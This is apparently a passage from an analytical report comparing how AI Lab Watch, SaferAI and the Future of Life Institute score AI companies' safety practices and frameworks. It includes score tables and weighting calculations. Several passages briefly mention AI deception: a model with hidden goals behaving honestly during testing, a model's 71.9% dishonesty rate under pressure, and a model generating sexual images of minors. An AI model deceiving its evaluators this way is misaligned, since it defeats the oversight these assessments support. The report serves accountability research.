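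Another objection, from a reader of Stein-Perlman's *Introducing AI Lab Watch* (2024), is that Google has far more experience protecting its assets than OpenAI or Anthropic and probably has better security. Stein-Perlman shared the impression but found it hard to capture the quality of a company's security with objective criteria and public information. The objection could affect first place, because Google DeepMind would draw level with Anthropic if its 2025 mark for extreme security were 59% instead of 5%. Still, the category is about preparing for attacks by the most capable states, and having better ordinary security than a start-up doesn't show that Google is doing so.

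Some of the disagreement comes from different views of the danger. One critic thought the 2024 site concentrated on rogue AI while presenting itself as a tracker of extreme risks in general. The critic was also surprised that Microsoft scored 1% for risk assessment, since every company had promised the White House to check for such hazards. The 2025 weights still reflect Stein-Perlman's priorities, with 21% for scheming and 12% for misuse, but swapping those two weights changes no company's rank. Microsoft still scored 1% for risk assessment in 2025, and the disagreement over that score is about evidence. The critic took a signed commitment as a sign that the company was doing the work, and Stein-Perlman mostly didn't.

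Another reader wanted to change the weights and see the effect, so Stein-Perlman put the 2024 scores into a spreadsheet. Others asked for a simpler version that would spread more widely. Stein-Perlman thought this would need criteria that more people agreed on, scoring by recognised experts and a credible organisation behind it, and expected someone else to produce one soon.

### A snapshot from July 2025

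Stein-Perlman has not maintained the site since September 2025. The newsletter stopped at the same time. In mid-2026, the last issue listed on Reletter's *AI Lab Watch* directory page was from September 2025, on the companies' policy advocacy. The scores therefore predate every 2026 revision of the frameworks.

The scores also predate xAI's first finished framework, which it published in August. At the time of the July update, xAI had only a draft. The final version probably wouldn't have gained xAI many points. In *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* (2025), Stein-Perlman concluded that it did very little to reduce risk. To address loss of control, the framework required that, before release, a model lie less than half the time on MASK, a benchmark of whether models tell the truth under pressure. Stein-Perlman objected that the benchmark has almost nothing to do with catastrophic misalignment,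 because a model with hidden goals could behave honestly during testing, and that a limit of half would be far too high even if the benchmark were relevant.

A week after publishing its framework, xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, which had a dishonesty rate of 71.9%. xAI argued in the model's documentation that the result wasn't a serious concern for a coding tool, but the framework made no exception for coding tools. The Information reported the violation, which Stein-Perlman had pointed out, when California's governor signed SB 53. The scorecard has no category for whether a company follows its own framework, and Stein-Perlman checked this in the newsletter instead.

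## SaferAI's scoring of written commitments

SaferAI, a French nonprofit that works on AI risk management, scores only a company's safety framework, whereas AI Lab Watch gives little credit for having one. In *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) graded the twelve published frameworks, as they stood in October 2025, against 65 criteria. They released a revision in March 2026 with slightly different marks and "Providers" instead of "Companies" in the title. The scores below come from the revision unless otherwise noted.

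| Company | Risk identification | Risk analysis and evaluation | Risk treatment | Risk governance | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 26% | 21% | 41% | 49% | 34% |
| OpenAI | 32% | 28% | 38% | 35% | 33% |
| Meta | 23% | 27% | 20% | 15% | 21% |
| Google DeepMind | 22% | 21% | 27% | 12% | 20% |
| Microsoft | 7% | 13% | 28% | 25% | 18% |
| Amazon | 11% | 16% | 23% | 21% | 18% |
| xAI | 22% | 21% | 5% | 16% | 16% |

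Each dimension makes up a quarter of the total score. The leading labs don't rank together as they do on AI Lab Watch. Google DeepMind scores below Meta and closer to xAI than to OpenAI. G42, an AI company in the United Arab Emirates, ranks third of the twelve companies with 24%.

### The four dimensions

The criteria come from industries with long experience of dangerous technology, such as aviation and nuclear power. SaferAI had adapted those industries' practices to AI in an earlier paper. The four dimensions roughly follow the order in which a company would need them.

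A company first has to identify its risks. It should cover the main risks in the research literature, justify any it leaves out, look for risks nobody has listed yet, and work out the steps by which each could lead to harm. It then decides how much risk it will accept, which Stelling and colleagues call its risk tolerance. Their example is less than a 1% chance per year of more than $500 million in economic damage.

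Nobody can measure a probability like that directly, so the company needs proxies. A key risk indicator tracks danger, usually through a model's performance on a test of a harmful ability. A key control indicator tracks how well the safeguards work, for instance by how often they resist attempts to trick the model. For each threshold on the risk indicator, the company should state what level the control indicator must reach, and commit to halting if it can't reach that level.

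Risk treatment covers safeguards and ongoing testing to check whether a model has crossed a threshold or a safeguard has stopped working. Governance covers who makes the decisions, who can challenge them and who audits the result.

All twelve companies score 0% for expressing their risk tolerance fully in numbers, and only OpenAI, Meta and the start-up Magic score as high as 10% for attaching probabilities to a described scenario.

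### The marking scale

A framework receives one of seven marks on each criterion: 0%, 10%, 25%, 50%, 75%, 90% or 100%. The steps are small at the ends and large in the middle because Stelling and colleagues think that telling absence from a bare mention takes precision, while middling efforts are harder to separate. A mark of 10% means the framework barely acknowledges the point, 50% means it gives adequate information with important gaps, and 90% means it gives comprehensive detail. Because the marks are defined mostly by how much detail a framework gives, nearly every criterion rewards specificity.

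SaferAI has no separate criterion for commitment strength, but it gives lower marks for discretionary wording wherever that wording occurs. For example, xAI gets 50% for its procedures for escalating incidents because it describes its responses in some detail but keeps discretion over every step. OpenAI gets 25% for letting outsiders retest its safeguards because it promises this only if it considers the test necessary and good testers are available. SaferAI has to judge how much to deduct for a word like "may". Because the scale moves in steps, replacing "will" with "may" can leave a mark unchanged or lower it by a whole step, which is 25 points in the middle of the scale.

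Stelling and colleagues argue that discretion matters most when the pressure to release a model is strongest, and that companies should bind themselves in advance for those moments. But they grant that flexible wording may be sensible if a framework's main purpose is to help a company learn how to manage unfamiliar risks. Flexible wording is a bigger fault if the purpose is to let outsiders hold the company to its promises. The rubric mostly suits this second purpose, so it will probably undervalue some frameworks for readers who care more about the first.

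SaferAI scores both security measures and deployment safeguards in two ways and counts only the higher score. One score is for defining the measures precisely and showing that they are sufficient, and the other is for having a strong process for outsiders to verify them. By this report's check of the published marks, the second score was not higher than the first for any of the twelve companies, so promises of independent verification under these two headings added nothing to anyone's total. OpenAI's deployment safeguards, for instance, scored 40% the first way and 25% the second.

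One researcher scored the first three dimensions and another scored governance. Two more then reviewed the scores and the reasons, and the group revised them until little disagreement remained. This is weaker than having two people score independently, because the reviewers saw the first scores before forming a view. Readers can, however, check the published reasons for each score.

The revision gives some idea of how much the scores still depend on judgment. In December 2025, Meta scored 75% for its policy on halting development and OpenAI scored 25%. In March 2026, both scored 50% on the same frameworks. Regrading like this mostly cancelled out in the totals, and none of the seven companies' totals changed by more than about a point.

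### What each criterion is worth

Stelling and colleagues weighted each criterion by how important they judge it to be for managing risk. The criteria sit in a hierarchy of up to five levels, so a criterion's share of the total is the product of the weights above it. The shares in this table are this report's own calculations.

| Criterion | Weights multiplied | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Covers the main risks in the literature | 25% × 40% × 50% | 5% |
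| Justifies the risks it leaves out | 25% × 40% × 50% | 5% |
| Publishes models of how each risk leads to harm | 25% × 40% × 40% | 4% |
| Halts work if safeguards fall short | 25% × 65% × 20% | 3.25% |
| Has an internal audit function | 25% × 20% × 50% | 2.5% |
| Involves external auditors | 25% × 20% × 50% | 2.5% |
| Defines how it makes go/no-go decisions | 25% × 25% × 25% | 1.6% |
| Repeats its evaluations often enough | 25% × 50% × 40% × 25% | 1.25% |
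| Lets outside evaluators report without interference | 25% × 50% × 10% × 15% | 0.2% |

The policy on halting, which many readers would consider central to a safety framework, makes up about a thirtieth of the score. Explaining why the company left out a risk carries more weight. The seven companies' marks for halting run only from 10% (Google DeepMind) to 50% (Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and xAI), so the policy separates their total scores by at most 1.3 points. The two audit criteria together make up 5% of the score.

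xAI's 50% for halting is surprising, since METR found no conditions for halting development in xAI's framework. The two groups were looking for different things. METR's element concerns halting development, while SaferAI's criterion accepts a pause in development or deployment, and also credits a process for withdrawing a released model. Microsoft, which METR credited with halting conditions, gets only 25%.

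Five of the 65 criteria explicitly require numbers, such as a quantitative threshold for a dangerous capability or for security, and together they account for about 8.6% of the total. The seven companies scored 25% or less on each of these criteria, except for Google DeepMind's 50% on quantitative security thresholds. Most of the credit for specificity therefore comes from detailed description, and a framework can score fairly well without giving outsiders any number to check.

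The score does not depend on whether the company follows its framework. Even the risk culture criteria, which seem to concern conduct, are scored from text. xAI gets 58% for culture, second only to Anthropic's 63%, partly because its framework says the company "seriously considers safety and security" and promises to protect whistleblowers. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute reported "no evidence of a meaningful safety team" at xAI. Culture has only 2.5% of the weight, so a zero for it would lower xAI's overall score by less than 1.5 points.

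### Where the companies gain and lose

Governance and risk treatment contribute most to the differences in the companies' total scores. By this report's calculation, the gap between the best and worst of the seven companies is worth 9 points of the total in each of these categories, compared with 6 in risk identification and 4 in risk analysis.

Anthropic leads because of its governance scores. It gets 75% for having a Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the framework, and 75% for its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body outside the board that sees its safety reports. It also gets 90% for letting staff report breaches anonymously and for promising not to impose non-disparagement terms that would discourage them from raising safety concerns in public. Its 100% for how often it repeats evaluations is the only full mark any company earned on any criterion.

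OpenAI gets 0% for that criterion and 0% for having an executive risk officer. It makes up most of the difference with a broader list of risks and with 90% each for its internal Safety Advisory Group and its board's Safety and Security Committee, which leaves it one point behind Anthropic. Moving a single mark by one step, such as from 50% to 75% on risk coverage, would be enough to close the gap or put Anthropic clearly ahead.

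Two thirds of the gap between Google DeepMind and Anthropic comes from governance, where Google DeepMind's 12% is the lowest of the seven. Google DeepMind's framework names no executive risk officer, no owner for each risk and no board committee. Meta scores only 15% on governance, but it has the highest mark of all twelve companies for modelling how a risk turns into harm. Meta describes workshops with outside experts to build threat scenarios, and says it may add new risk domains as a result.

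Microsoft and Amazon score better on governance than Meta or Google DeepMind. Microsoft gets 75% for delegating risk decisions to named kinds of senior executive, 50% for independent internal audit, and 90% for describing its governance structure to outsiders, the highest mark on that criterion. Its 7% for risk identification lowers its total. The version SaferAI marked covered few risk domains, did not justify the omissions and published no risk models. Microsoft's 2026 framework has since added two domains, and each 25-point increase in its risk coverage score would add 1.25 points to its total.

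Amazon's best area is security. It scores 90% for defining its security measures and 50% for showing that they are sufficient, both the highest of any company, perhaps because it runs a large cloud business. But it scores 0% both for stating how often it will repeat evaluations and for monitoring whether its safeguards still work.

xAI does relatively well on the first two dimensions. It equals Anthropic on risk analysis and beats Microsoft by 15 points on risk identification, helped by 50% marks for publishing risk models and for having outsiders validate them. Then it gets 5% for risk treatment. The framework earns nothing for defining its security measures, for testing models as hard as an attacker would, or for monitoring its safeguards.

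The order of Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI therefore depends partly on the equal weights. Meta scores higher than Microsoft on identification and analysis but lower on treatment and governance, so a rubric that gave enough weight to treatment and governance would rank Microsoft above Meta.

Meta's published score for risk thresholds also doesn't match the marks it is based on. The study gives 33%, but the marks are 50%, 0% and 25%, with weights of 45%, 45% and 10%, which average 25%. Risk threshold scores for several other companies are off by smaller amounts. Recalculating all seven totals from the individual marks changes none of them by more than about half a point and leaves the published order unchanged, though Microsoft and Amazon are almost exactly tied.

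### How rewording changed two scores

xAI and Google DeepMind both replaced their frameworks while SaferAI was working on its scores, xAI in August 2025 and Google DeepMind in September. The Future of Life Institute's *Risk Governance* (2025) reproduces SaferAI's governance marks from July, before either change. Setting them beside the two later sets shows what the new wording cost, and also what regrading cost.

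| Company and criterion | Share of total | July 2025 | December 2025 | March 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| xAI: owners for each key risk | 1.6% | 75% | 75% | 25% |
| xAI: escalation after incidents | 1.6% | 75% | 50% | 50% |
| xAI: external auditors | 2.5% | 50% | 10% | 10% |
| xAI: sharing information with industry and government | 0.4% | 50% | 25% | 25% |
| **xAI: governance overall** | 25% | 23% | 19% | 16% |
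| Google DeepMind: committee advising management | 0.8% | 90% | 10% | 10% |
| Google DeepMind: governing bodies outside the board | 2.5% | 50% | 10% | 10% |
| Google DeepMind: internal audit | 2.5% | 0% | 25% | 10% |
| Google DeepMind: sharing information with industry and government | 0.4% | 10% | 10% | 50% |
| **Google DeepMind: governance overall** | 25% | 16% | 12% | 12% |

xAI's February draft committed the company to having outside red teams test its safeguards. (Red teams are experts who attack a system to find its weaknesses.) The August version says only that xAI "may also provide" vetted red teams with unredacted copies of its publications. The mark for external auditors fell from 50% to 10%, which costs a full point of the total. The draft also promised to notify law enforcement immediately in an emergency, where the August text has "we may notify". The lower mark for escalation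 costs another 0.4 points.

The fall from 75% to 25% for risk owners came only in March 2026, when Stelling and colleagues scored the same August text a second time. So about four of the seven points that xAI lost on governance came with the new framework, and about three came from the reviewers changing their minds about it. xAI's total fell from 18% to 17% and then to 16%.

Google DeepMind lost points largely because it removed the names of its review councils. Version 2.0 of its Frontier Safety Framework listed three councils that might review a decision, including the AGI Safety Council. Version 3.0 refers instead to an "appropriate governance function". The marks for an advisory committee and for other governing bodies both dropped to 10%, which took 1.7 points off the total by this report's calculation. Google DeepMind may still have the councils, but an outsider can no longer tell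 from the framework who reviews what, which is a loss under any rubric that measures written commitments.

Other edits made the framework vaguer about risk itself:

- Version 2.0 defined one threshold for AI research ability as substantially accelerating progress, "e.g. 2x", compared with 2020–2024 rates. Version 3.0 compares it with "historical rates" and drops the figure.
- For cyberattacks, one shared definition replaced two separate thresholds with quantitative benchmarks.
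- A safety case, the structured argument that a model is safe enough, "will be updated" through red-teaming in version 2.0. In version 3.0 it "may be updated if deemed necessary".
- Version 3.0 lets Google DeepMind weigh how much risk its model adds compared with competitors' models when it decides on release. Version 2.0 had no such provision.

As a result, Stelling and colleagues lowered their marks for risk tolerance, thresholds and the monitoring of safeguards. But Google DeepMind's total is 20%, as it was in July 2025, so the new version probably gained about as many points elsewhere as it lost.

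Stelling and colleagues note that a company may make such edits because it learned that its first promise was badly designed, or because it is simplifying its public text while doing more internally. Without a change log, outsiders can't tell whether an edit has one of these explanations or means the company is retreating from its commitment. In an older case, OpenAI's first framework, a beta version, committed it to keep searching for unknown categories of catastrophic risk. Its current framework doesn't, and OpenAI now scores 0% on that criterion, along with eight other companies.

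### From all public documents to frameworks only

SaferAI's first edition, published in October 2024, worked differently. It scored companies from 0 to 5 based on everything they had published, including model cards and research papers. SaferAI's paper *Towards Quantitative AI Risk Management* introduced the system, defined strong risk management as a score above 4, and concluded that every company was far from that level.

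*Top AI Labs Have 'Very Weak' Risk Management, Study Says* (Chow, 2024) reported the results in TIME. SaferAI ranked Anthropic first. It rated OpenAI and Google DeepMind "weak" and Meta and Mistral "very weak". xAI came last with 0 out of 5 and had not yet published even a draft framework. The ranking did not include Microsoft or Amazon.

The second edition, in July 2025, used the 65 criteria and the percentage scale. Semafor's *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (2025) described it as a review of the companies' safety frameworks. Anthropic scored 35%, OpenAI 33%, Meta 22%, Google DeepMind 20% and xAI 18%. OpenAI took second place from Google DeepMind, which also fell behind Meta. Siméon Campos, SaferAI's founder, explained that Google did good safety research but made few solid commitments in its policies.

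Stelling and colleagues give two reasons for the narrower scope. First, large companies publish more, so a scorecard that counts everything tends to favour them. Second, a model card shows what a company did once, while a framework states what the company will keep doing. Their example is open-ended red-teaming, in which testers look for risks nobody has defined in advance. A 2022 research paper described red-teamers at Anthropic doing this, but Anthropic's framework doesn't commit to it, and the company scores 0% on that criterion.

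Both reasons are sensible, but the choice hurts some companies more than others. Companies lose credit for good testing that they describe in model cards, and they are not penalized for ignoring a good framework. Google DeepMind seems to have lost the most from the change, but it is hard to tell how much, because between the two editions SaferAI also rewrote its criteria and several companies published new frameworks. For example, Meta published its first in February 2025, and OpenAI published its second version in April.

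The change helped xAI and Meta, whose frameworks came out in time for the second edition. In nine months, xAI's score rose from zero to within two points of Google DeepMind's, based on a draft framework.

### Limits and conflicts of interest

Stelling and colleagues defend scoring documents even though a company may do more or less than it writes down. They argue that companies have little reason to keep harmless risk management plans secret, and that a safety team too weak to shape a public commitment may also be unable to influence a release decision. They acknowledge that the ratings could encourage safetywashing, in which companies write good commitments but don't act on them, and cite xAI's release of Grok 4 without a model card despite its commitment to share evaluation results.

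The criteria may also suit some companies better than others. On 16 of the 65, the highest score belongs to a company outside the five that the study treats as the frontier (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta). Perhaps these five have something to learn from the rest. Bold promises may also be easier to make for a company whose models are not yet dangerous enough to trigger them, a possibility Stelling and colleagues raise.

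The study also has a conflict of interest, since SaferAI helped G42 write its framework. G42's third place depends on governance, where it scores 90% for both its dedicated risk committee and its annual external audits. Its average on the other three dimensions would put it behind Meta and Google DeepMind. A company advised by the people who write the criteria is likely to include what the criteria require, so G42's rank warrants some caution.

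G42's marks don't affect the seven companies' own scores, but they do raise the benchmark the study uses for every company, a "peer ceiling" of 54%. This is the score a framework would get if it combined the best mark that any of the twelve companies earned on each criterion. By this report's calculation, removing G42 would lower the ceiling by about 1.5 points. The ceiling is three times the median score of 18%, which Stelling and colleagues take as a sign that companies could improve a great deal by copying one another. The ceiling also shows how severe the scale is, since Anthropic's 34% is nearly two thirds of what the industry's best existing practices would earn together.

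The most serious limit of the scoring is now its age. Stelling and colleagues scored version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which Anthropic replaced with version 3 while they were finishing their revision. Version 3 dropped the commitment to pause unilaterally, and Anthropic published a long explanation that Stelling and colleagues praise as a model of openness about change.

Anthropic might lose its lead over OpenAI if SaferAI scored them again. With every other score unchanged, lowering Anthropic's halting score from 50% to 25% would reduce its total by 0.8 points and leave it narrowly ahead. Lowering it to 10% would reduce the total by 1.3 points and put OpenAI first. These are not predictions, because Version 3 could also gain or lose points on the other 64 criteria. The Future of Life Institute reported in July 2026 that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had, like Anthropic,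 weakened or voided their pledges to pause unilaterally, so OpenAI's halting score could fall too. If Anthropic and OpenAI lost the same amount, their order would not change.

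## The AI Safety Index's expert panel grades

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from powerful technologies, uses SaferAI's criteria as the indicators for one part of its AI Safety Index and asks a panel of outside experts to assign the grades. It has published four editions, in December 2024, July 2025, December 2025 and July 2026. In the latest, Meta ranks fourth of nine companies and xAI seventh. In the December 2025 edition, xAI was fourth and Meta sixth.

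### Thirty-seven indicators and seven reviewers

The July 2026 edition, which the Future of Life Institute calls Summer 2026, has 37 indicators in six domains:

| Domain | Indicators | What reviewers look at |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | 6 | Tests the company has run on its flagship model, not tests it has promised |
| Current harms | 9 | Safety benchmarks, privacy, watermarking, incidents, military use |
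| Safety frameworks | 4 | The published framework, under SaferAI's four headings |
| Existential safety | 4 | Plans and research for controlling AI that matches or exceeds humans |
| Governance and accountability | 4 | Legal structure and protection for whistleblowers |
| Information sharing | 10 | Openness about models, voluntary commitments, incident reports, stance on regulation |

The institute's staff gathered evidence until 3 June 2026 from company documents, research papers, benchmark results and news reports. They also emailed the companies a 35-question survey about matters that rarely become public, such as whistleblowing rules and the terms on which outside testers work. They arranged the evidence in grading sheets with a column for each company.

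The risk tolerance sheet given to reviewers lists how companies define severe harm. OpenAI defines it as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. xAI defines a catastrophic event as one causing more than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage. Google DeepMind separates severe harm from significant harm without describing either in detail. The sheet also prints the matching provisions of the EU Code of Practice and of state laws such as SB 53 beside these entries. It contains no grades, and the institute tells reviewers that the legal provisions are background and not a grading standard.

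The seven reviewers who graded the companies included machine learning professors such as Stuart Russell of Berkeley and governance specialists such as Robert Trager of Oxford. Each reviewer covered only the domains that fit their expertise and gave each company one letter grade per domain. The letters convert to numbers, from 4.3 for A+ to 0 for F. A company's domain score is the average of the reviewers' grades, and its overall score is the average of the six domain scores.

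Each domain therefore makes up 16.7% of a company's grade, which is the share its safety framework directly affects. Indicators within a domain have no fixed weights. If a reviewer weighted them equally, each of the four framework indicators would count for 4.2% of the grade and each of the ten information-sharing indicators for 1.7%. But a reviewer may also base the whole domain grade on one indicator.

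Readers can rarely tell how reviewers arrived at their grades, because the institute keeps individual grades confidential and publishes only selected comments. One reviewer said in the July 2025 edition that they had emphasised risk treatment and governance when grading frameworks, since without someone in charge "the quality of risk understanding is kind of moot". It is unknown whether any other reviewer weighted the domain that way.

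### How many people stand behind a grade

The institute doesn't say how many reviewers graded each domain either, but the number can be inferred fairly well from the decimals in its older editions. Each letter grade converts to a number with one decimal place, so the average of two grades always has 0 or 5 as its second decimal. Averaging three grades gives thirds, and averaging four often gives quarters.

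The Future of Life Institute's panel had six members in July 2025. Every domain score outside existential safety has 0 or 5 as its second decimal, so this report infers that two reviewers probably graded risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks and governance. Each information sharing score equals the value of a single letter grade, so either one reviewer graded that domain or its reviewers agreed on all seven companies. The existential safety scores are consistent with three reviewers.

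By December 2025 the panel had grown to eight members, and the Future of Life Institute had begun requiring grades from at least three of them for each domain score. The same method suggests that three reviewers graded current harms, four each graded risk assessment and safety frameworks, five graded governance, five graded most of information sharing, and six graded existential safety. One reviewer changing a C to a B moves a domain score by a quarter of a point when four people grade it and by half a point when two do.

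The July 2026 report doesn't repeat the rule about three reviewers. It also prints only letter grades for the domains, while the two previous editions printed scores to two decimals, so the check no longer works.

### Grades in four editions

| Edition | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Meta | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | C | D+ | D+ | F | D- |
| July 2025 | C+ (2.64) | C (2.10) | C- (1.76) | D (1.06) | D (1.23) |
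| December 2025 | C+ (2.67) | C+ (2.31) | C (2.08) | D (1.10) | D (1.17) |
| July 2026 | C+ (2.66) | C (2.28) | C (2.01) | D+ (1.32) | F (0.65) |

Letter grades can exaggerate small differences in score. A company gets the highest letter whose value its score reaches, so in December 2025 DeepSeek's 1.02 earned a D and Alibaba Cloud's 0.98 a D-. OpenAI's score fell by only 0.03 when its grade dropped from C+ to C in July 2026. The institute seems to have made an error in reporting that grade, since its scorecard gives OpenAI a C and its text a C+. The C is correct, because OpenAI's score is below the 2.3 needed for a C+.

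Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind rank above Meta and xAI however the domains are weighted. In December 2025, each of the three scored higher than both Meta and xAI in all six domains. The smallest gap was in information sharing, where Google DeepMind scored 2.28 and xAI 2.20. In July 2026, all three again had higher letter grades than Meta and xAI in every domain.

Among the leading labs, Anthropic had the highest score in every domain in December 2025. OpenAI's second place was a little less secure, because Google DeepMind did better on current harms and existential safety. By this report's calculation, current harms would have needed just over half of the total weight for Google DeepMind to tie OpenAI. In July 2026, reviewers put OpenAI first on risk assessment, ahead of Anthropic, for its broader set of tests and its use of outside testers, although both companies got a C+.

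### How xAI and Meta changed places

| Domain | xAI, Dec 2025 | Meta, Dec 2025 | xAI, July 2026 | Meta, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | D (1.18) | D (1.18) | D- | D+ |
| Current harms | F (0.57) | D+ (1.33) | F | D- |
| Safety frameworks | D+ (1.50) | D+ (1.62) | D | C- |
| Existential safety | F (0.40) | F (0.33) | F | F |
| Governance and accountability | D (1.20) | D (1.28) | F | D+ |
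| Information sharing | C (2.20) | D- (0.85) | D | D+ |

In December 2025, Meta and xAI had the same letter grade in four of the six domains. Meta scored higher on current harms and xAI on information sharing, which left xAI 0.08 ahead overall. By this report's calculation, the two would have tied if 3.6 percentage points of weight had moved from information sharing to current harms. They would also have tied if information sharing had counted for 11.6% instead of 16.7%, with the other five domains still weighted equally. Without information sharing, Meta would have led by 1.15 to 0.97.

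xAI's C for information sharing had little to do with its safety framework. Reviewers credited Elon Musk's frequent public statements about extreme risks and the release of Grok's system prompt (the standing instructions that steer the model), which came after two controversial incidents. Meta had the lowest score because its leaders had dismissed existential risk and it had lobbied hard against regulation. The order of the two companies in that edition rested largely on what they said in public and to legislators.

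By July 2026, Meta's letter grade was at least as high as xAI's in every domain. Both got an F in existential safety, but an F covers scores from 0 to just under 0.7, so xAI could still be ahead there. Even with the largest lead that two Fs allow, xAI would pass Meta overall only if existential safety made up more than about 57% of the weight.

xAI's six domain scores added up to 0.46 points more than Meta's in December and about 4.0 points less in July, a swing of roughly 4.5 points. The letter grades limit how much of that swing could have come from each domain, which helps in judging the possible causes. The shares below are this report's own calculations.

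Revised frameworks explain little of the swing, because the safety frameworks domain accounted for between 6% and 20% of it. The grading sheets included Meta's new framework, from April 2026, but xAI's sheet still covered the outdated August 2025 version. The reviewers therefore graded the same xAI text in both editions and gave it a lower grade the second time.

The survey probably mattered more. xAI had answered the previous surveys but not this one, while Meta answered this one after ignoring the last two. Governance and information sharing, the domains that depend most on survey answers, accounted for between two fifths and four fifths of the swing. In December xAI had no public whistleblowing policy, but reviewers could credit its survey response, which described who oversaw the process, how independent investigations were and what protection staff had against retaliation. In July xAI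 did not respond, and its governance grade fell from D to F.

The survey does not explain all of this. Reviewers also noted that Meta's attitude to advanced AI risks had shifted after a change of leadership, and described xAI as "largely silent on most policy questions" apart from Musk's own support for a California bill, SB 1047. Meta's answers would not all have helped it, either. The reviewers thought its whistleblowing policy reasonable on paper, but marked the company down for enforcing a non-disparagement agreement.

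The two new indicators, on safety incidents and military use, both belong to the current harms domain. They can't have helped Meta much, since its grade there fell from D+ to D-, with reviewers citing a $375 million jury finding over children's safety. xAI already had an F there and kept it, after reports that Grok had generated sexual images of minors. Current harms accounted for at most 5% of the swing and may have narrowed the gap. The reviewers explicitly weighed military use only in Anthropic's case.

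Risk assessment accounts for another 7% to 22%, and this part seems to come from what the companies did. Meta had run more internal and external tests than before. One reviewer found "gaping holes" in xAI's testing, which included no data on how well its models can do AI research.

The panel also changed between the two editions. Trager joined for July, and Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Jessica Newman, who were on the December panel, are no longer on it. Because each panelist's grades are confidential, the effect of these changes can't be measured. The leading labs' overall scores moved by at most 0.07. Among the lower-ranked companies, Meta gained 0.22, while the other four lost between 0.11 (Alibaba Cloud) and 0.55 (DeepSeek). The new panel may have been harsher towards weak companies, or those four may have stood still while expectations rose. A stricter panel can't fully explain the changes,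 because Meta's score rose.

### SaferAI's criteria under different judges

The safety frameworks domain is the part of the index closest to SaferAI's own scorecard.

| Edition | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Meta | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | C (2.15) | C (2.00) | D+ (1.50) | D+ (1.50) | D+ (1.50) |
| December 2025 | C+ (2.65) | C+ (2.55) | C+ (2.45) | D+ (1.62) | D+ (1.50) |
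| July 2026 | B- | C+ | C | C- | D |

The grading sheets given to reviewers in July 2025 included SaferAI's marks for every criterion. Like SaferAI, the panel ranked Anthropic first and OpenAI second, but it ranked Meta, Google DeepMind and xAI equally, while SaferAI had given them 26%, 22% and 19%. The Future of Life Institute attributes such differences to the weights reviewers used, and this report's calculations make that plausible. If risk treatment and governance together had about 83% of the weight instead of half, SaferAI's own marks would put the three companies within half a percentage point of one another. One reviewer described emphasizing these two areas, though 83% is a rather extreme version of that emphasis.

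Later editions of the index kept SaferAI's headings but left all the scoring to the panel, and the panel's ranking then diverged further from SaferAI's. In December 2025 the reviewers scored Google DeepMind 0.83 points above Meta, while SaferAI scored Meta slightly higher. Both assessed the September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's framework. The panel praised it for covering manipulation and misalignment and for its early-warning tests, whereas SaferAI had marked it down for its vaguer wording.

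Google DeepMind's jump from 1.50 to 2.45 is less impressive than it looks, though. OpenAI's score rose from 2.00 to 2.55 between the first two of these editions, even though its framework did not change between April 2025 and June 2026. Anthropic's score rose by half a point over the same months, also with an unchanged framework. The panel had new members and, it seems, twice as many people grading this domain. So a shift of half a point can come from the judges alone. Meta's rise from December 2025 to July 2026 was smaller than that, and xAI's fall was no larger, so neither is good evidence that Meta's framework got better or xAI's got worse.

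The reviewers' written comments help explain why Meta now leads xAI in this domain, even though xAI's framework contains more numbers. xAI has numerical thresholds, including one based on its models' answers to restricted biology and chemistry questions. But its framework doesn't specify what happens when a model crosses them or who decides, and reviewers called the thresholds "effectively non-binding". They credited Meta with strong threat modelling, meaning its account of how harm could happen, but criticised it for disclosing no thresholds for chemical and biological risks and for giving its board no power over deployment.

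Grades in this domain are based on a framework's expected results, not its wording. In the July 2025 sheets, an A meant that the framework "virtually guarantees prevention of catastrophic risks", a C meant moderate confidence that it would prevent them, and an F meant very low confidence or no framework. A reviewer who takes this literally has to guess how a company will behave under pressure, which cannot be determined from the text. If the scale stayed the same, Anthropic's B- in July 2026 puts its framework close to "a high degree of confidence". Yet one reviewer in that edition wrote that Anthropic's retreat from its promise to pause had "undermined safety frameworks across the board", and Russell, in a comment on the Future of Life Institute's summary page, said that companies now plan to release systems "even if it's demonstrably unsafe to do so". Most graders apparently gave more weight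 to the detail in Anthropic's framework, its responsible scaling officer and its outside reviews than to the lost promise.

Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud have published no framework and still got a D-, one step below xAI's D. Reviewers gave them some credit for their safety teams and for signing general commitments. Having no framework therefore lowered a company's grade only slightly more than having a weak one.

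### Why Microsoft and Amazon have no grade

The index doesn't cover Microsoft or Amazon because the institute looks for companies that make the most capable models. For the December 2025 edition, it started from the top ten models on LMArena, a public leaderboard where users vote between anonymous answers. For the July 2026 edition, it used the leaderboard (now called Arena) but also checked whether each company was still investing in frontier models, and it required at least one company each from North America, Europe and Asia.

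The institute has made several exceptions to its rule for including companies. It kept Meta in December 2025, when Meta had no frontier model, because Meta was still investing in superintelligence. It kept DeepSeek on similar grounds in July 2026. It included Mistral to represent Europe, and Mistral ranked last. It made no exception for Microsoft or Amazon.

The July 2026 edition's choice of companies is odd for comparing safety frameworks, because four of the nine have no framework to grade, while Microsoft and Amazon, which have published theirs, are missing. The choice makes more sense for the index as a whole, since four of its six domains concern how companies test, research and run their AI, and a company without a frontier model has less to evaluate in those areas. The absence of Microsoft and Amazon is not evidence that their policies are good or bad.

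### Credit for cooperating with the institute

Two of the ten information sharing indicators concern the institute's own projects. One is whether a company completed the institute's survey, and the other is whether it endorsed the institute's October 2025 statement on superintelligence, which calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it will be safe and controllable.

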